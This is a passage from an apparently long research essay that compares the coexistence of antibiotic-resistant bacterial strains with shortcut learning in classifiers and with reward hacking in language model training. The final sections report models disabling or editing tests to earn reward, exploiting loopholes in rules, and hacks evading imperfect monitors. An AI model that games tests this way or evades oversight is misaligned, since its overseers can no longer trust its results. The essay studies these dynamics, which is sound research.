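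The researchers then repeated the runs with $k_o$ smaller than $k$, so that each strain inhibited itself more than it inhibited the other. When a host already carries both strains, any new infection is by a strain already present, so self-inhibition makes these later infections rarer. The table shows the share of runs in which the strains coexisted.

| Model | $k_o = k$ | $k_o = \tfrac{7}{8}k$ | $k_o = \tfrac{3}{4}k$ | $k_o = \tfrac{1}{2}k$ |
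|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16% | 32% | 47% | 69% |
| Treated class | 19% | 31% | 42% | 62% |
| Day care | 20% | 43% | 62% | 80% |
| Dual transmission, best case | 29% | 47% | 61% | 79% |
| Takeover within the host | about 10% | – | – | – |

In the simple model, the strains coexist only in a thin band where their reproduction numbers are almost equal. It would be a strange coincidence if so many countries and drugs fell within that band. The treated class was supposed to protect the resistant strain by reserving some hosts for it, but it mainly made that strain more likely to eliminate the susceptible one. The 29% for dual transmission comes from a version in which 90% of transmissions from hosts with both strains pass on both, and other versions gave 16% to 21%. All these percentages depend on the ranges the researchers chose, so the comparison between models is more informative than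 any single figure.

Self-inhibition makes by far the largest difference, but it breaks the rule about identical strains, so it is legitimate only if real strains inhibit themselves more than each other. Colijn and colleagues knew of no evidence that resistance itself changes which immune response a pneumococcus provokes. However, resistance is more common in some serotypes than in others, and carrying certain serotypes gives people some immunity to those serotypes. Resistant and susceptible strains may therefore meet this condition on average. Immunity of this kind also helps to explain why so many closely matched serotypes circulated before vaccination.

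Competition inside the host may also explain coexistence. *Population structure across scales facilitates coexistence and spatial heterogeneity of antibiotic-resistant infections* describes a model by Davies and colleagues in which a resistant strain does best while it is rare. When a rare resistant strain shares a host, it is usually with the susceptible strain, so treatment removes its competitor. Once the resistant strain is common, it more often shares a host with other resistant bacteria, and treatment then gives it no advantage. This mechanism can maintain coexistence across a wide range of parameter values, but only in species where several strains often live in the same host.

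### Conversion by treatment and supply from outside

A strain that is losing the competition can survive if new cases of it keep arising from another source. In Kuddus and colleagues' tuberculosis model, whose equations appear in the previous section, failed treatment of susceptible infections produces new resistant ones. If the susceptible strain has an $R_0$ of 2 and the resistant strain an $R_0$ of 1.5, the resistant strain would die out without this conversion. With the 3.5% conversion they assume, it settles at about 13% of infections, or about 7% with the higher of the two disease death rates that fit their paper.

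The susceptible strain holds the uninfected share of the population at one half, so each resistant case causes only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 new ones by transmission. Conversion of susceptible cases to resistant ones adds the other 0.25 needed to keep the number of resistant cases steady. If doctors prevented conversion, the resistant strain would slowly disappear, even though transmission causes most of its cases.

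This explanation suits tuberculosis better than pneumococcus. Pneumococci become resistant to penicillins and macrolides by acquiring genes from bacteria that are already resistant, which rarely happens during treatment. If treatment rarely converted susceptible strains into resistant ones, resistance would usually stay close to zero, but often tens of per cent of pneumococci are resistant.

Susceptible strains can also persist because they keep arriving from outside the population. *Recent approaches in computational modelling for controlling pathogen threats* describes an early simulation of 10,000 people who exchanged bacteria with their environment, in which an influx of susceptible strains balanced the selection for resistant ones. The same could happen in a hospital where antibiotics favour resistant bacteria but new patients keep bringing in susceptible ones. Pneumococcus has no such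 environmental source because it lives only in people.

### Groups with different treatment rates

Resistance may be an advantage in one part of a population and a disadvantage in another. *Population structure across scales* includes a model with two groups of equal size, where everyone in one group receives the drug and nobody in the other does. Suppose the drug reduces the susceptible strain's transmission by 90%, and resistance reduces transmission by 20%. If the groups have no contact with each other, the susceptible strain has an $R_0$ of 2.5 in the untreated group and 0.25 in the treated group, while the resistant strain has an $R_0$ of 2 in both. Each strain outcompetes the other in one group, so both persist in the population.

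Contact between the groups makes coexistence harder to sustain. With a drug this effective, the two strains coexist stably in the model only if transmission between groups is less than about 70% of transmission within them and the fitness cost of resistance is intermediate. When they do coexist, both strains are present in both groups.

Researchers disagree about how much mixing between groups still allows strains to coexist. In the day-care model, even a little mixing tended to end coexistence. Lehtinen, Blanquart and colleagues (2019), in *On the evolutionary ecology of multidrug resistance in bacteria*, likewise say that modest transmission between groups makes them behave like one population. *Population structure across scales* suggests that coexistence can persist with more mixing, partly because it assumes that groups receive either full treatment or none, whereas treatment rates in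 the day-care model differ at most sixfold.

The number of groups matters too. The paper simulates networks of 20 groups, each linked to three others, and counts coexistence as robust if each strain causes at least 10% of infections in at least 80% of the groups. When resistance lowered a strain's fitness by 20%, some networks met this standard with between 20% and 40% of groups treated. Coexistence was more likely when the treated groups were clustered, and overall resistance was higher when they were scattered among untreated ones. With the same amount of treatment, resistance could differ by up to 30 percentage points between networks. That might explain why resistance levels differ so much between European countries with similar antibiotic use.

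Differences between places can sustain both strains only if each strain is the fitter one somewhere. In *Competition-exclusion and coexistence in a two-strain SIS epidemic model in patchy environments*, Doumatè, Issa and Salako (2023) modelled people moving between places with different transmission and recovery rates. They proved that, under certain conditions, a strain with the higher reproduction number both overall and in every place drives the other to extinction.

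### Length of carriage and resistance to several drugs

Bacteria can differ in the same way that groups of people do. Some pneumococcal serotypes stay in the nose and throat for longer than others, so they are more likely to encounter an antibiotic before the host clears them naturally. Lehtinen and colleagues treat each serotype as a separate competition between susceptible and resistant versions. If people take the antibiotic at a rate $\tau$, clear the bacterium at a rate $\mu$, and resistance carries a fitness cost $c$, the resistant version wins when

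$$(1-c)\left(1+\frac{\tau}{\mu}\right) > 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\tau}{\mu} > \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The ratio $\tau/\mu$ is the average number of antibiotic courses people take in the time they would need to clear the bacteria naturally. If resistance has a cost of 10%, this ratio must exceed 0.11 for resistance to spread. Suppose people take the drug once every ten months on average. A serotype carried for one month then has a ratio of 0.1 and stays susceptible, while one carried for two months has a ratio of 0.2 and becomes resistant. Susceptible and resistant strains therefore both persist in the population, although each serotype has only one of them. This explanation requires something else, such as immunity to particular serotypes, to stop the serotypes from driving each other out.

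The same reasoning predicts that resistances to different drugs will gather in the same strains. Suppose that drug $a$ makes up a share $\gamma_a$ of all antibiotic use, and that total use is $T$. Resistance to that drug then wins wherever

$$\frac{T}{\mu} > \frac{1}{\gamma_a}\cdot\frac{c_a}{1-c_a}.$$

The left side of the inequality depends only on the hosts and the serotype, and the right side only on the drug. A serotype that exceeds one drug's threshold therefore exceeds every lower threshold. In the example below, three drugs account for 60%, 30% and 10% of use, and resistance to each reduces a strain's fitness by 5%.

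| Antibiotic courses per carriage ($T/\mu$) | Drug A, threshold 0.09 | Drug B, threshold 0.18 | Drug C, threshold 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | susceptible | susceptible | susceptible |
| 0.10 | resistant | susceptible | susceptible |
| 0.20 | resistant | resistant | susceptible |
| 0.60 | resistant | resistant | resistant |

Three drugs allow eight combinations of resistance and susceptibility, but only these four occur. With $n$ drugs, the model allows $n+1$ of the $2^n$ combinations. The allowed combinations are nested, so a strain with a rare resistance also has all the more common ones.

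Lehtinen and colleagues looked for this pattern in six collections of bacteria. Between 62% and 84% of samples had nested resistances, and resistances occurred together more often than expected by chance. In pneumococci from Maela in Thailand, serotypes with longer carriage were also resistant to more drugs, though the correlation was weak (0.27). The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a resistant strain survives treatment and so is carried longer.

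These results fit the model, but other explanations could also produce them. One mechanism can protect a bacterium from several drugs, and resistance genes can spread together on the same piece of DNA. Lehtinen and colleagues did not test whether such explanations fit the data better or worse than their model. The pattern should also weaken where groups take different mixtures of drugs, as adults and children do. Still, their model implies that strains with many resistances can be common even when they are not replacing the others. Similarly, an AI failure that has survived several rounds of suppression could be concentrated where suppression is most intense, and might not spread elsewhere.

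### Incomplete cross-immunity

So far the strains have competed mainly for hosts who carry little or no infection. They can also compete through cross-immunity, when infection with one strain protects a host against the other. In *Revisiting the exclusion principle in epidemiology at its ultimate limit*, Gavish (2024) asked whether a strain can survive alongside a rival that spreads far more easily when this protection is incomplete.

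Suppose the stronger strain, with reproduction number $R_1$, has already settled in the population. Only a share $1/R_1$ of people are then fully open to infection. Most of the others have recovered from the stronger strain. Let $\sigma$ be their susceptibility to the weaker strain and $\eta$ their infectiousness if they catch it, both relative to people with no previous infection. The number of new cases that one case of the weaker strain would cause is its invasion number:

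$$\hat R_2 = R_2\left[\frac{1}{R_1} + h\,\sigma\,\eta\left(1-\frac{1}{R_1}\right)\right],$$

where $h$ is the proportion of those others who have recovered, about 0.98 in Gavish's examples. With complete cross-immunity, $\sigma$ is zero and the invasion number is just $R_2/R_1$, so the weaker strain cannot spread. With incomplete cross-immunity, the bracket approaches $h\sigma\eta$ as the rival gets stronger, instead of falling towards zero. If $h\sigma\eta R_2$ is greater than 1, the weaker strain can therefore survive beside any rival that spreads easily enough.

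In one of Gavish's simulations, the weaker strain has an $R_0$ of 1.5, and people who have recovered from its rival are 75% as susceptible to it as anyone else. The weaker strain survives against rivals with an $R_0$ of 5 or 10, with invasion numbers of about 1.19 and 1.15. At equilibrium, about 0.5% of people have the weaker strain and 1.5% have the stronger one.

A strain can even survive this way with an $R_0$ below 1, but incomplete cross-immunity is not enough by itself. Previous infection with the rival must also make people more susceptible to the weaker strain, or more infectious with it, than usual. In Gavish's example, the weaker strain has an $R_0$ of 0.6, there is no cross-immunity, and people who have already had the stronger strain are three times as infectious with the weaker one. The weaker strain dies out beside a rival with an $R_0$ of 1.5, where its invasion number is 0.99,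 but survives beside rivals with an $R_0$ of 5 or 10, because they infect enough people first.

Suppressing the stronger strain would have opposite effects on the weaker one in these two cases. When the weaker strain has an $R_0$ of 1.5, reducing the stronger strain's $R_0$ from 5 to 1.5 raises the share of people infected with the weaker strain from about 0.5% to 0.72%. This is displacement, but total infection still drops by almost half because the stronger strain falls from 1.5% to 0.4%. When the weaker strain has an $R_0$ of 0.6, the same reduction eliminates it. We therefore cannot tell from coexistence alone whether suppressing one strain will help the other.

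### Conditions for coexistence

A useful general test for coexistence is to introduce a little of each strain where the other is established. If both can spread when rare, neither is likely to disappear. Doumatè and colleagues proved that an equilibrium with both strains exists when both pass this test (both invasion numbers exceed 1), provided that everyone moves between places at the same rate. Gavish warns that in more complex models, a strain that can invade may not survive. A strain that fails the test can still persist if conversion from the other strain or an outside source keeps supplying it.

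The mechanisms above suggest the following conditions, which apply equally to other kinds of variant and host. One of them may be enough:

- Each variant limits its own spread more than it limits the other's. To check, compare how easily a host with variant A acquires B with how easily it acquires more of A.
- Each variant is the fitter one in some group of hosts, and most transmission stays within groups. This requires measuring both variants' reproduction numbers in every group, along with transmission between groups.
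- Hosts that have had the stronger variant remain open enough to the weaker one. Multiply the weaker variant's $R_0$ by these hosts' relative susceptibility and relative infectiousness. The result should be clearly above 1, and if the weaker variant's own $R_0$ is below 1, the stronger variant also has to be widespread.
- Suppressing one variant keeps turning some cases of it into the other. If so, blocking that conversion should make the converted variant die out.
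- A source outside the population keeps reintroducing the losing variant. Tracing where new cases come from, or cutting off the source, would reveal this.
- The variants are almost equally fit. In that case, a small change in treatment should be enough to make one of them take over.

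## Does removing one learned shortcut strengthen another?

An image classifier can easily learn several shortcuts at once, such as using the background, a nearby object and a watermark, because each helps predict the label in training. It is less clear whether training the classifier not to use one shortcut makes it rely more on the others.

### The Whac-A-Mole experiments

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tests this with UrbanCars, a set of images that each show a car against a background, with another object beside it. The classifier must decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background matches the car type in 95% of training images, and so does the other object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow. The two matches are independent, so both shortcuts mislead at once in only 0.25% of training images.

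The researchers tested four methods that use labels for a shortcut to train a classifier not to rely on it. They provided labels only for the background. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate each classifier was on unusual images than on a mixture like the training set.

| Training method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
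| Extra weight on the worst groups | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Domain-independent training | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Equal numbers from each group | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Retraining the last layer | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |

All four methods reduced the accuracy lost to unusual backgrounds but increased the accuracy lost to unusual objects. The reverse happened when only the object was labeled. Li and colleagues concluded that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others, and compared this to Whac-A-Mole. However, the classifiers lost less accuracy on images where both shortcuts were misleading (last column), which complicates that conclusion.

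They found a similar pattern in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of its pictures of cartons carry a watermark, and classifiers learn to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark to every test image raised one classifier's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After the researchers retrained its last layer on images with altered textures, to reduce its reliance on texture, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points. They suggest that altering the textures left the watermark intact or even made it stand out more. If so, the retraining strengthened the watermark shortcut directly, and the two shortcuts need not have competed.

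Li and colleagues called for a theory of the effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) repeated the warning that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025) proposed a way to mitigate several shortcuts at once but still described the effects of their interactions as unknown.

### How shortcuts add up

Ali Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* sets out a theory of a simple classifier that adds up evidence from several features to choose between two labels. The classifier is supposed to use one feature, called the core, such as the shape of the car. The other features are shortcuts. In training, each feature points to the right label most of the time, independently of the others. In use, a shortcut may point to the wrong label much more often.

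The salience of a feature is the amount of evidence it contributes to the classifier's decision. If a feature agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ in training, its salience is

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

In the logistic case, the classifier is a logistic regression trained on unlimited data. A feature that agrees with the label 73% of the time has a salience of about 1, and one that agrees 88% of the time has a salience of about 2.

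A developer covers a shortcut by editing every training example so that the shortcut appears at random, for instance by giving each car a random background. The shortcut then agrees with the label half the time, so its salience is $\log 1 = 0$. The other saliences do not change, because each depends only on how often its own feature agrees with the label.

Inputs fall into groups according to which shortcuts mislead. Let $F$ be the set of shortcuts that mislead in a group, $K$ the covered set and $U$ the uncovered set. If the core points to the right label, the group's margin is

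$$M_K(F) = s_c + s_{\text{help}} - s_{\text{mislead}},$$

where $s_c$ is the salience of the core, $s_{\text{help}}$ is the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts that point to the right label in that group, and $s_{\text{mislead}}$ is the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts that mislead. The margin is the evidence for the right label minus the evidence for the wrong one, and covered shortcuts contribute nothing to either. The classifier gets the group right if the margin is above zero.

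Suppose the core has a salience of 1 and two shortcuts each have a salience of 2. The table shows each group's margin.

| Covered | Neither misleads | Only the first misleads | Only the second misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| First | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without coverage, the classifier gets an input right when only the second shortcut misleads, because the two shortcuts cancel out and leave only the core's contribution (1 + 2 − 2 = 1). Covering the first shortcut lowers the margin to 1 − 2 = −1. Alavi calls this loss of accidental support, since the first shortcut was no more legitimate than the second but happened to support the right answer. When both shortcuts mislead, covering the first raises the margin from −3 to −1.

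Two general results follow. The worst group is always one in which every uncovered shortcut misleads, so its margin is $s_c - \sum_{j \in U} s_j$. Covering another shortcut removes a term from that sum, which means that accuracy on the worst group never falls as coverage grows. But covering shortcut $j$ lowers the margin by $s_j$ in every group where $j$ had been helping. It turns such a group from right to wrong exactly when

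$$0 < M_K(F) \le s_j.$$

In the example, the margin was 1 and the covered shortcut had a salience of 2, so the condition held.

A guarantee about the worst group is weak evidence about the total number of errors. Suppose the shortcuts in the example mislead as often in use as in training, about 12% of the time each. Among inputs where the core is right, the original classifier errs only when both shortcuts mislead, which happens in 1.4% of cases. After the developer covers the first shortcut, the classifier errs whenever the second misleads, so the error rate rises to 12%. Covering both reduces it to zero. Covering only one shortcut can therefore raise the average error rate even though it improves the worst group's margin.

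Developers do not always have to cover every shortcut. The model gets every group right once the core's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts, and covering the most salient shortcuts first is the quickest way to reach that point. If the second shortcut in the example had a salience of 0.5, covering the first would be enough.

The rule also explains much of the UrbanCars table. If a method removes the background shortcut completely, the classifier should do equally badly on unusual objects whether or not the background is also unusual. The losses are nearly equal for domain-independent training (27.0 and 25.2 points) and for the method that used equal numbers from each group (36.4 and 35.8 points). The other two methods seem to have removed the background shortcut only partly, since their classifiers still did much worse when both the object and the background were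 unusual.

### Tests with four and eight shortcuts

Alavi first checked the rule in simulations of the simple classifier. It correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. Neural networks are a harder test because they learn their own features and don't have to add them up in this way.

The first network learned to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. Each photograph carried four artificial shortcuts: a patch in one corner, a colour tint, a coloured border and a faint striped pattern. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained five networks for each of the 16 possible choices of which shortcuts to cover, and tested every network on all 16 combinations of helpful and misleading shortcuts. With no shortcuts covered, accuracy was 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% on the worst group. Covering all four raised accuracy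 on the worst group to 70.9%.

Individual groups often got worse as more shortcuts were covered. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average in groups where the newly covered shortcut had been helping and another, still uncovered, misled. It rose by 28.1 points on average where the newly covered shortcut had itself been misleading. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Consistent with the additive part of the theory, adding the separate effects of the shortcuts on each image predicted accuracy almost perfectly in groups where several of them misled ($R^2 = 0.996$).

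In groups where no misleading shortcut remained uncovered, covering a helpful one reduced accuracy by 8.5 points on average, although the theory predicted that no answers would change. Most of this drop came from covering the last remaining shortcut, which lowered accuracy by 24.5 points, compared with 1.8 for earlier steps. The theory assumes that the core points to the right label in these groups, but without shortcuts the networks could tell cats from dogs only about 73% of the time. On the harder photographs, the shortcuts alone had been producing the right answer. Covering all the shortcuts therefore also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images, from 99.2% to 73.0%.

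The result for the worst group held with small exceptions. Two of the 32 steps that covered one more shortcut significantly reduced that group's accuracy, but by less than one point and from a level already close to zero.

In a second experiment, Alavi added four more shortcuts and covered only the original four. In groups where only the new shortcuts misled, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of these 15 groups and improved in none. In the other four, only one shortcut misled, and the remaining shortcuts outweighed it. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.2%, so a developer who tested only on those images would have missed the damage.

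Having many shortcuts also makes each one harder to find. When the original network had eight, randomising one changed at most 1.3% of its answers, because the others still pointed to the same label. Searching for shortcuts by checking for changed answers found none in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the network's margin found all eight in every run. A shortcut that a developer discovers only after a correction may have existed before it, as with the unmasking of pneumococcal serotypes.

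### Tests on photographs and text

The bird experiment used more realistic images and networks already trained on large image collections. Alavi pasted photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds, and added a watermark to some of them. The background matched the label 95% of the time, and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. The networks were ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. Alavi either retrained all of CLIP or kept its features fixed and trained only a new last layer.

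The table shows what happened to each shortcut when the other was covered. Salience here is the average change in the network's output when a shortcut switches from helpful to misleading. Accuracy is measured on images where only the uncovered shortcut was misleading.

| Network | Uncovered shortcut | Its salience | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Watermark | 2.6 → 3.3 | 97.3% → 93.5% |
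| ResNet-50 | Background | 4.4 → 5.0 | 91.9% → 86.2% |
| CLIP, fully retrained | Watermark | 2.6 → 4.0 | 98.4% → 94.8% |
| CLIP, fully retrained | Background | 2.6 → 4.1 | 96.2% → 90.1% |
| CLIP, last layer only | Watermark | 5.6 → 4.9 | 96.2% → 89.5% |
| CLIP, last layer only | Background | 5.5 → 5.6 | 94.5% → 84.2% |

Accuracy fell in all six cases, but the worst group still improved at every step. For ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% with no coverage to 93.4% with only the background covered, 85.8% with only the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered.

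For these networks, the theory predicts only which way accuracy will move, not how far. When Alavi put ResNet-50's average saliences into the formula, every group had a positive margin before any correction, so no group should have changed from right to wrong. The accuracy losses came from individual photographs with unusually small margins.

Evidence from text is weaker. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes many shortcuts in language models, including negation words and words shared between two sentences. Alavi trained a language classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on examples designed to expose reliance on shared words. A first round of corrections, which mostly made the second sentence wordier, reduced accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%. With six kinds of correction, accuracy rose to 62.3%. Alavi calls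 the initial fall a Whac-a-Mole step, but making sentences wordier was also the edit most likely to change the correct answer by mistake, which could explain the fall without any interaction between shortcuts.

### Why this is not competitive release

In the logistic case, covering one shortcut leaves the weight of every other shortcut unchanged. The uncovered shortcut causes more errors only because the covered one no longer offsets it. This is displacement rather than competitive release, because the shortcuts do not compete during training. They oppose each other only when the classifier makes a decision on an input for which they indicate different classes.

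Weights can also appear to grow in another version of the theory, where the training data contain no exceptions and the classifier learns the boundary that separates the two labels most widely. In one of Alavi's examples, covering the first of three shortcuts raises the second's share of the classifier's total weight from 0.467 to 0.548. But the core's share rises by the same factor, so the second shortcut gains no weight relative to the core. Any group that the classifier starts to get wrong is one for which the covered shortcut had favored the correct label.

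The bird networks suggest that loss of support can be enough to lower accuracy in practice too. With CLIP's features fixed, accuracy dropped by 6.7 and 10.3 points even though the uncovered shortcut's salience fell or hardly changed. Salience rose when the whole network was retrained, but it depends on the scale of a network's outputs, which varies between training runs. In ResNet-50, covering the watermark raised the background's salience by 14% and the bird's by about 20%, so the background became slightly weaker relative to the bird. In the fully retrained CLIP networks, the uncovered shortcut's salience rose by more than half. Alavi doesn't report the bird's salience for those networks, so the shortcut may really have become stronger there.

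The clearest sign of strengthening comes from one of the five cat-and-dog runs. The network at first barely used the striped pattern. Randomising it changed the output by 0.08 on average, less than harmless edits such as adding slight noise. Alavi then covered the other three shortcuts and retrained the network from the same starting weights, after which randomising the pattern changed the output by 2.97. This result is much closer to competitive release. Perhaps the first three shortcuts had fitted the training images so well that the network had few errors left from which to learn the fourth. Strengthening was not typical, however, since the average salience of uncovered shortcuts across all covered sets was 5.27, slightly below the 5.50 of networks with no coverage.

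To tell which mechanism is at work, a developer therefore needs to measure both how many errors the uncovered shortcut causes and how strongly the model relies on it compared with the core. The answer may be different for reinforcement learning, because strategies there do compete for the model's attempts.

### Incomplete and faulty corrections

A correction can also be partial because it reaches only some of the training examples. In simulations where Alavi edited half of them, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the covered shortcut kept some of its weight and still supported the right answer. Neural networks got little of this protection. In the cat-and-dog experiment, the average loss where support disappeared was 29.9 points with half of the examples edited and 32.7 with all of them edited. Editing only half reduced the correction's benefit much more, with accuracy on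 the worst group reaching 40.3% instead of the 70.9% achieved with full coverage.

Corrections that damage the core feature can make a shortcut they don't target relatively stronger. Suppose an automatic editor is meant to replace the background but sometimes replaces the bird as well, and the image keeps its old label. The bird then contradicts the label, while a watermark the editor doesn't target usually still agrees with it. Training on such images teaches the classifier to rely more on the watermark than on the bird.

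Under the formula, slight damage to the core is enough to cause this. A core that agrees with the label 95% of the time has a salience of 2.9, higher than an uncovered shortcut's salience of 2. If 10% of the edits reverse the core, it agrees only 86% of the time and its salience drops to 1.8. The shortcut then determines the prediction whenever the two disagree, although its own weight hasn't changed.

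In the bird experiment, ResNet-50 with only the background covered had 93.4% accuracy on the worst group when all edits were sound, and 63.4% when 5% of them were faulty. With both shortcuts covered, the same share of faulty edits reduced accuracy only from 98.2% to 96.8%. Alavi had predicted that the network with only the background covered would tolerate up to 10% faulty edits. After seeing this prediction fail, Alavi revised the calculation to account for water birds making up only 21% of the images, which lowered the limit to about 3%.

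## Does penalising one reward hack promote another?

One reward hack is usually enough to earn full marks, so a model that uses one in an attempt has little reason to use another. When a penalty makes that hack less common, the model may replace it with another hack or with honest work, depending largely on how much reward each earns.

### Competition for a model's attempts

Many training methods compare a model's attempts with one another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a common one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

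Suppose a model chooses between several strategies, and an adjustable score $\theta_i$ determines the probability $p_i$ that it uses strategy $i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

If training changes each score at a rate equal to the strategy's advantage, the probabilities follow

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the strategy's reward and $\bar r$ is the average. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. The probabilities sum to one, so a strategy can grow only at the expense of others, much as strains compete for a fixed number of hosts. The ratio of any two strategies changes exponentially at a rate of $r_i - r_j$. The best-paid strategy therefore ends up with nearly every attempt, which is competitive exclusion with reward in place of $R_0$.

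Suppose a model can earn a reward of 1 with hack A, 0.9 with hack B, or an average of 0.6 with honest work, which sometimes fails. Without a penalty, A earns the most. The expected penalty on A is the chance that a monitor catches it multiplied by the size of the penalty. If that is 0.05, A still earns the most, at 0.95. If it is more than 0.1, B earns the most, and increasing the penalty on A doesn't change that. Honest work earns the most only if the expected penalty is above 0.4 on A and above 0.3 on B. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies the same incentive argument to safety violations that an imperfect monitor sometimes misses.

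The table shows this model's results, starting from 1% A, 1% B and 98% honest work. In the penalised run, A has an expected penalty of 0.5 throughout. The time units are arbitrary.

| Time | No penalty: A | No penalty: B | No penalty: honest | A penalised: A | A penalised: B | A penalised: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 32% | 12% | 57% | under 1% | 17% | 83% |
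| 20 | 86% | 12% | 3% | under 1% | 80% | 20% |
| 40 | 98% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |

B grows at first even without a penalty, because it earns more than honest work. By time 10, B has risen from 1% to 17% with the penalty and to 12% without it, so a researcher who looked only at the penalised run might blame the penalty for the whole rise. By time 20, the penalty has made a large difference to B. It has also kept total hacking lower (80% instead of 97%), but only for a while.

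Real training can differ from the replicator equation, especially for rare strategies. Plain gradient ascent on the average reward changes each score at the rate $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, so a strategy the model rarely tries gets little reinforcement. Suppose the model uses A in 91% of attempts, honest work in 9% and B in one attempt in 10,000 when the penalty on A begins. The score for honest work then rises about 200 times as fast as the score for B, even though B gets a higher reward. Honest work could become the dominant strategy and keep B rare for a long time. Whether a penalty promotes another hack therefore depends on both that hack's reward and how often the model already uses it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

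Some experiments end with one hack dominating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test, so it can cheat by disabling the test or by changing the target to a number it can reach. One 7-billion-parameter model hacked 96% of the problems, almost always by disabling the test. A 3-billion-parameter model hacked 61%, always by changing the target.

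Both hacks earn full reward, so the replicator equation predicts that their ratio would stay constant. Under plain gradient ascent, the ratio shifts toward the more common hack as long as both earn more than average, which would explain why each model settled on one. Alternatively, each model may have only ever found one hack. The larger model had first learned from 15,599 worked examples by another model, which cheated in about 1.2% of them, and those examples may have taught the larger model a particular way to cheat. The smaller model had no such examples.

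### Conditions for several hacks to persist

Varied tasks can sustain several hacks, just as groups with different treatment rates can sustain several strains. Suppose hack A works only on tasks where the model can edit the tests, and hack B works only where it can see the tests but not edit them. If the model can tell these tasks apart, it learns to use A on the first kind and B on the second. Penalising A then gives the model no reason to switch to B, because B doesn't work on the tasks where it used A. Penalising A can promote B only if both hacks work on some of the same tasks, or if the model handles all tasks alike.

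Training methods can also reward variety directly. An entropy bonus adds reward for spreading probability over several strategies, often to stop the model from settling on one too early. If the bonus has weight $\tau$, the best achievable mixture is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the model in the worked example would use A in 72% of attempts, B in 27% and honest work in 1%. With an expected penalty of 0.5 on A, it would use A in 2%, B in 94% and honest work in 5%. With $\tau = 0.5$, the same penalty would raise B only from 36% to 50%, and honest work from 20% to 27%. For each value of $\tau$, B and honest work grow by the same factor, because the ratio between them depends only on their own rewards. An entropy bonus therefore keeps every behaviour in use, but penalising A still shifts some attempts to B.

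This kind of coexistence would fail Lipsitch and colleagues' test with identical strains, because the bonus pushes two equally rewarded hacks towards equal shares. Here, this push towards equal shares isn't a modelling error, because the bonus is a real part of the training method.

### Loopholes closed one at a time

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied the effect of closing each loophole after a model exploits it. They built 72 simulated rule systems, including 32 based on real regulations that governments or companies had later amended to close loopholes. The model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan. A second model simulates the plan's outcome and scores it. After each round of training, the system turns every successful exploit into a written patch and adds it to the rules, and plans that break a patch earn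 nothing.

On the 32 systems based on real regulations, the trained model found strategies matching 61.25% of the historical amendments (its recall), and 90.85% of its strategies matched at least one amendment. Four other models had a recall of 46% to 52% on these systems. On the other 40 systems, where the researchers had planted loopholes, the trained model's recall was about 52%. The researchers asked only for plans that would score well, not for loopholes.

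Recall counts a loophole as found even if the model used it only once, so it cannot fall as training continues and doesn't show whether any loophole became more common. To measure displacement, we would need to compare the patched run with a model that had the same training but no patches, and count how often each model used each loophole. The study's main comparisons are with searches that leave the model's weights unchanged. One drew the same total number of plans from the untrained model without patches and reached 53.75% recall. Another gave the untrained model the growing list of patches and reached 42.81%. The second search also worked in rounds rather than all at once, so the gap doesn't isolate the patches' effect, but it gives no sign that patches alone push a model towards more loopholes. Training increased recall considerably when patches were present, but its effect without them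 is unknown.

Competition between exploits could reasonably explain the later discoveries, since a patch removes all reward from the exploit it covers. But the model would also have found more loopholes just by making more attempts. The reward also gives extra credit to plans that beat the previous best score, which encourages the model to look for something new whether or not a patch has closed the old exploit.

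In the longest runs, Liu and colleagues trained on five of the historical systems for 100 rounds instead of 10. Discovery continued, but with falling returns.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Plans passing at the end | Recall |
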